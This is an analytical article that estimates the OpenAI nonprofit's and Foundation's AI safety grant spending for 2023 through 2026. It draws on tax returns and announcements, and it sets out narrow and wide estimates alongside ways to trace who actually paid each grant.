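This estimate includes grants from OpenAI's superalignment program because the nonprofit's tax return shows that it paid at least $4.9 million of them. OpenAI announced the program in December 2023 as $10 million in "fast grants" in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The announcement was in the company's name, so most readers would have assumed that the company was paying.

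The other $5 million or so is harder to trace. The nonprofit reported no superalignment grants for 2023. In 2024 it made no grants to individuals or foreign organizations, so any awards to them must have been paid by someone else or in another year. Its 2025 total could include at most about $1 million more in superalignment grants, if it made that year's other grants when it appears to have made them. Schmidt or the company may have paid the remaining sum of at least $4 million directly, or nobody may have awarded it. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, which may have cut the grant program short.

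The nonprofit's share may not have been OpenAI's money originally, either. The nonprofit received $5,023,159 in gifts in 2023, about the same amount as the superalignment grants it made the following year. OpenAI's list of large donors for 2023 has one entry, with the name and amount withheld. A single big gift, probably passed on by another charity, fits that list better than dozens of medium-sized ones. Nothing in the return connects the gift to the program, and the match in size may be a coincidence. But if an outside donor did supply the money, the 2024 figure is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI itself was willing to spend on safety.

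The final recipients are easier to identify here than with a regrantor, because the universities did the research themselves. The return doesn't name the researchers, but OpenAI's call for proposals offered graduate students one-year fellowships of $150,000. The Cornell and Pennsylvania grants are for that amount, so each may have supported a single student. The two grants of $950,000 probably paid for larger groups.

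### Following the Meridian million

The $1 million for the AI Safety Fund is the only grant in the 2023 and 2024 lists that clearly went to a pool for other people's research. The Frontier Model Forum launched the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from AI companies and private donors, and named the Meridian Institute as its administrator. That is probably why Observer lists the institute as the recipient instead of Meridian Prime. Meridian Prime may be an affiliate that held the money for the institute, but the similar names don't prove it.

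The public records that could carry the trail further are:

1. **Meridian Prime's own returns for 2024 and 2025.** If it passed the whole sum to the Meridian Institute, the institute should appear in Schedule I. If the two were related, Schedule R should list the connection.
2. **The Meridian Institute's last return.** A charity that disbands, as the institute has, must attach Schedule N to its final Form 990, with the assets it handed over and the name of whoever received them. If the fund still had money when the institute closed, this is where the next holder should appear.
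3. **The Frontier Model Forum's announcements.** These are the best place to look for the laboratories that the fund chose, including foreign ones.

OpenAI's share of any one grant from the fund can only be estimated, because the fund pooled money from several donors. For example, if OpenAI gave $1 million of a $10 million pool, its proportional share of a $300,000 grant to a testing laboratory would be $30,000. This method is only a convention, but it is better than crediting OpenAI with the whole grant.

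This estimate counts the nonprofit's $1 million once, in 2024, when the nonprofit recorded it. Adding the grants that the fund made to laboratories would count the same money twice. The laboratories may have received their shares later, and the administrator may have kept some of the money to cover its costs. If it kept 10 percent, for instance, the laboratories would have received $900,000.

The grant still counts under the narrow definition because the fund exists to support research on the safety of advanced AI models. The classification would need to be reconsidered if the fund's list of recipients showed that it also supports much other work.

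### 2025: almost nothing left over

The People-First AI Fund accounts for $40.5 million of the roughly $41 million that Slashdot reports for 2025, which leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, including safety.

Both numbers are rounded. "About $41 million" could mean anything from $40.5 million to $41.5 million, and the other figure, $40.5 million, could be off by $50,000 either way, so the remainder could be anywhere from nothing to $1.05 million. The reported number of recipients, "more than 200", doesn't narrow this range because the fund alone had 208.

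The timing of payments could also change the estimate. If the Foundation recorded $2 million of the December awards in 2026 instead of 2025, it must have given $2 million more to other recipients in 2025, and the remainder would be about $2.5 million. If it recorded some of the June 2026 awards early, the error would be in the other direction. Neither seems likely, since the Foundation planned to pay the December grants by the end of the year and the two totals match closely.

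Two old grants could explain the remainder. If the Center for AI Safety and Duke were each due a third payment of $333,333 in 2025, the nonprofit's total would have been about $41.2 million. With only the Center for AI Safety's payment, it would have been $40.8 million. A newspaper would round either figure to $41 million, so the nonprofit quite possibly started no new safety grants in 2025.

A reader with the 2025 return can replace this range with an exact figure. The Foundation published the names of the 208 fund recipients, so the reader can remove them from the Schedule I list, classify the remaining grants, and check Schedule F for foreign grants.

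The nonprofit's total giving rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025, while its safety grants fell from $6.3 million, or 82 percent of the total, to probably less than $1 million, or less than 3 percent. In 2025 it also became one of the richest charities in the country. The People-First grants probably support some work with teenagers or on online harms, but they were unrestricted.

### 2026: approved and paid

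The reported 2026 totals of $1 billion approved and several hundred million dollars paid appear together in two short Chinese items published online three minutes apart on 4 December 2026.

*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which 凤凰网 took from the technology site IT之家, takes the value of the Foundation's stake from the tax return that the New York Times obtained. It then refers to a Foundation spokesperson and gives the two totals without a source. TMTPost attributes the totals to the 2025 return, which is unlikely to be right. EconoTimes, writing the same day, gave the 2025 total but neither of the newer ones.

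Both figures most likely came from the Foundation's spokesperson, in the Times story of 1 December. Slashdot's excerpt doesn't include them, but it has several marked cuts where they could have been. Eight months before that story was the beginning of April, just after the Foundation set its billion-dollar goal. If the figures did come from the spokesperson, they are the Foundation's own account of its giving, and no outside record confirms either.

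Neither figure is broken down by program, so an estimate of safety grants has to start from the resilience announcement in June. These are the results under different assumptions:

| What is counted | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Grants with a public recipient and amount | $0 | $17.2 million |
| The June round, if the four areas got equal shares | $33 million to $65 million | $130 million |
| The June round, if everything except SecureBio's grant went to model safety | $113 million | $130 million |

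The first row is the only one that rests on a named grant, SecureBio's for detecting disease outbreaks.

In the second row, the lower narrow figure counts only the model safety area. The upper one also counts the whole area of AI's effect on young people, some of which would be research on harm from chatbots. Under an equal split, the true figure could be a bit higher than the upper one, because the Foundation might also pay for safety grants from its biology budget. Zaremba wants to make it harder for malicious people to get the expertise to build a biological weapon, and testing whether AI models supply that expertise would be a safety grant.

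The third row is a ceiling, and an unrealistic one, because it assumes that cybersecurity and young people got nothing.

An equal split is only a convenient assumption. Model safety could have received less, because few organizations can test frontier models and AI companies already spend a lot on this work, as Zaremba acknowledges. It could also have received more, because he wants both independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and these would be expensive to build.

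These figures are all for approvals, and payments will be much lower. If the Foundation has paid $300 million of the $1 billion, and has paid resilience grants at the same rate as the others, recipients have received about $39 million for resilience. Under an equal split, $10 million to $20 million of that would be for safety in the narrow sense. A news story could therefore defensibly report $130 million, $33 million or $10 million for "AI safety" in 2026.

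The Foundation may also have approved more resilience grants since June. At least $335 million of the reported $1 billion has no public description. If all of that went to resilience, the wide figure would be about $465 million, but some of the money presumably went to health.

### Grants from the company

The OpenAI company also funds outside researchers and nonprofits, and that money does not belong in the totals above. It announced grants for policy projects in August 2026 and funding for child-safety research in November. The child-safety funding is especially easy to mistake for the Foundation's, because the Foundation's resilience program also covers young people.

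Mistakenly adding the company's $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, the British research fund, to the nonprofit's grants would roughly double the nonprofit's safety total for 2023 through 2025 under the narrow definition.

The superalignment awards and the AI Safety Fund show that it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit the company with money that came from the nonprofit. OpenAI joined the AI Safety Fund as a company, but the contribution came from the nonprofit's bank account. The name on an announcement and the website that hosts it are both weak evidence of who paid. The page about the 2026 community grants is on the OpenAI Foundation's own site, but it links to an announcement of the first fund on the company's site.

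Readers can tell whether the nonprofit made a grant in 2023 or 2024 by checking its tax return. No return is available yet for 2026, so they have to rely on the wording of the announcement. "The OpenAI Foundation is awarding" is fairly good evidence that the nonprofit is paying, but "OpenAI is committing" could refer to either the nonprofit or the company. In that case, asking the recipient may be quickest, since it has to know which organization signed the agreement. Its accounts or website may also name the funder.

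Once the 2026 return is published, a grant's absence from it will not prove that the company paid for the grant, because the return can leave out conditional grants and the names of foreign recipients.

A separate list of the company's grants is still useful. A researcher who wants to know whether OpenAI as a whole supports independent safety work should add the two lists, taking care with joint projects, but one who wants to know what the charity does with its wealth should use only the nonprofit's list.

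### The four years side by side

| Year | Narrow | Wide | All grants by the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $333,333 | $1,846,712 | $2,641,712 |
| 2024 | $6,260,333 | $6,260,333 | $7,610,333 |
| 2025 | $0 to $1.05 million | $0 to $1.05 million | About $41 million |
| 2026, approved | $33 million to $65 million, assuming equal shares | More than $130 million | About $1 billion by early December |
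| 2026, paid | Unknown | Unknown | Several hundred million dollars |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from signed tax returns, and a reader can reproduce them row by row. The 2025 range comes from subtracting one rounded number from another. The 2026 figures rely on the Foundation's own totals, and those in the narrow column also rely on an assumption about how it divided them.

If the equal split is roughly right, the Foundation approved at least four times as much for safety in the June round as the nonprofit gave in the previous three years. The June safety grants, at $33 million to $65 million, would still be only 0.13 to 0.26 percent of the promised $25 billion.

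The announcements give a rough idea of how the $25 billion might divide between its two areas. Since April the Foundation has announced about $225 million for health and $130 million for resilience, so resilience has 37 percent of that money. But the undescribed $335 million is almost as large as those two sums combined. If it all went to health, the resilience share would fall to 19 percent, and if it all went to resilience, the share would rise to 67 percent. Applied to the full $25 billion, those shares would give resilience between about $5 billion and $17 billion, not all of which is necessarily for AI safety.
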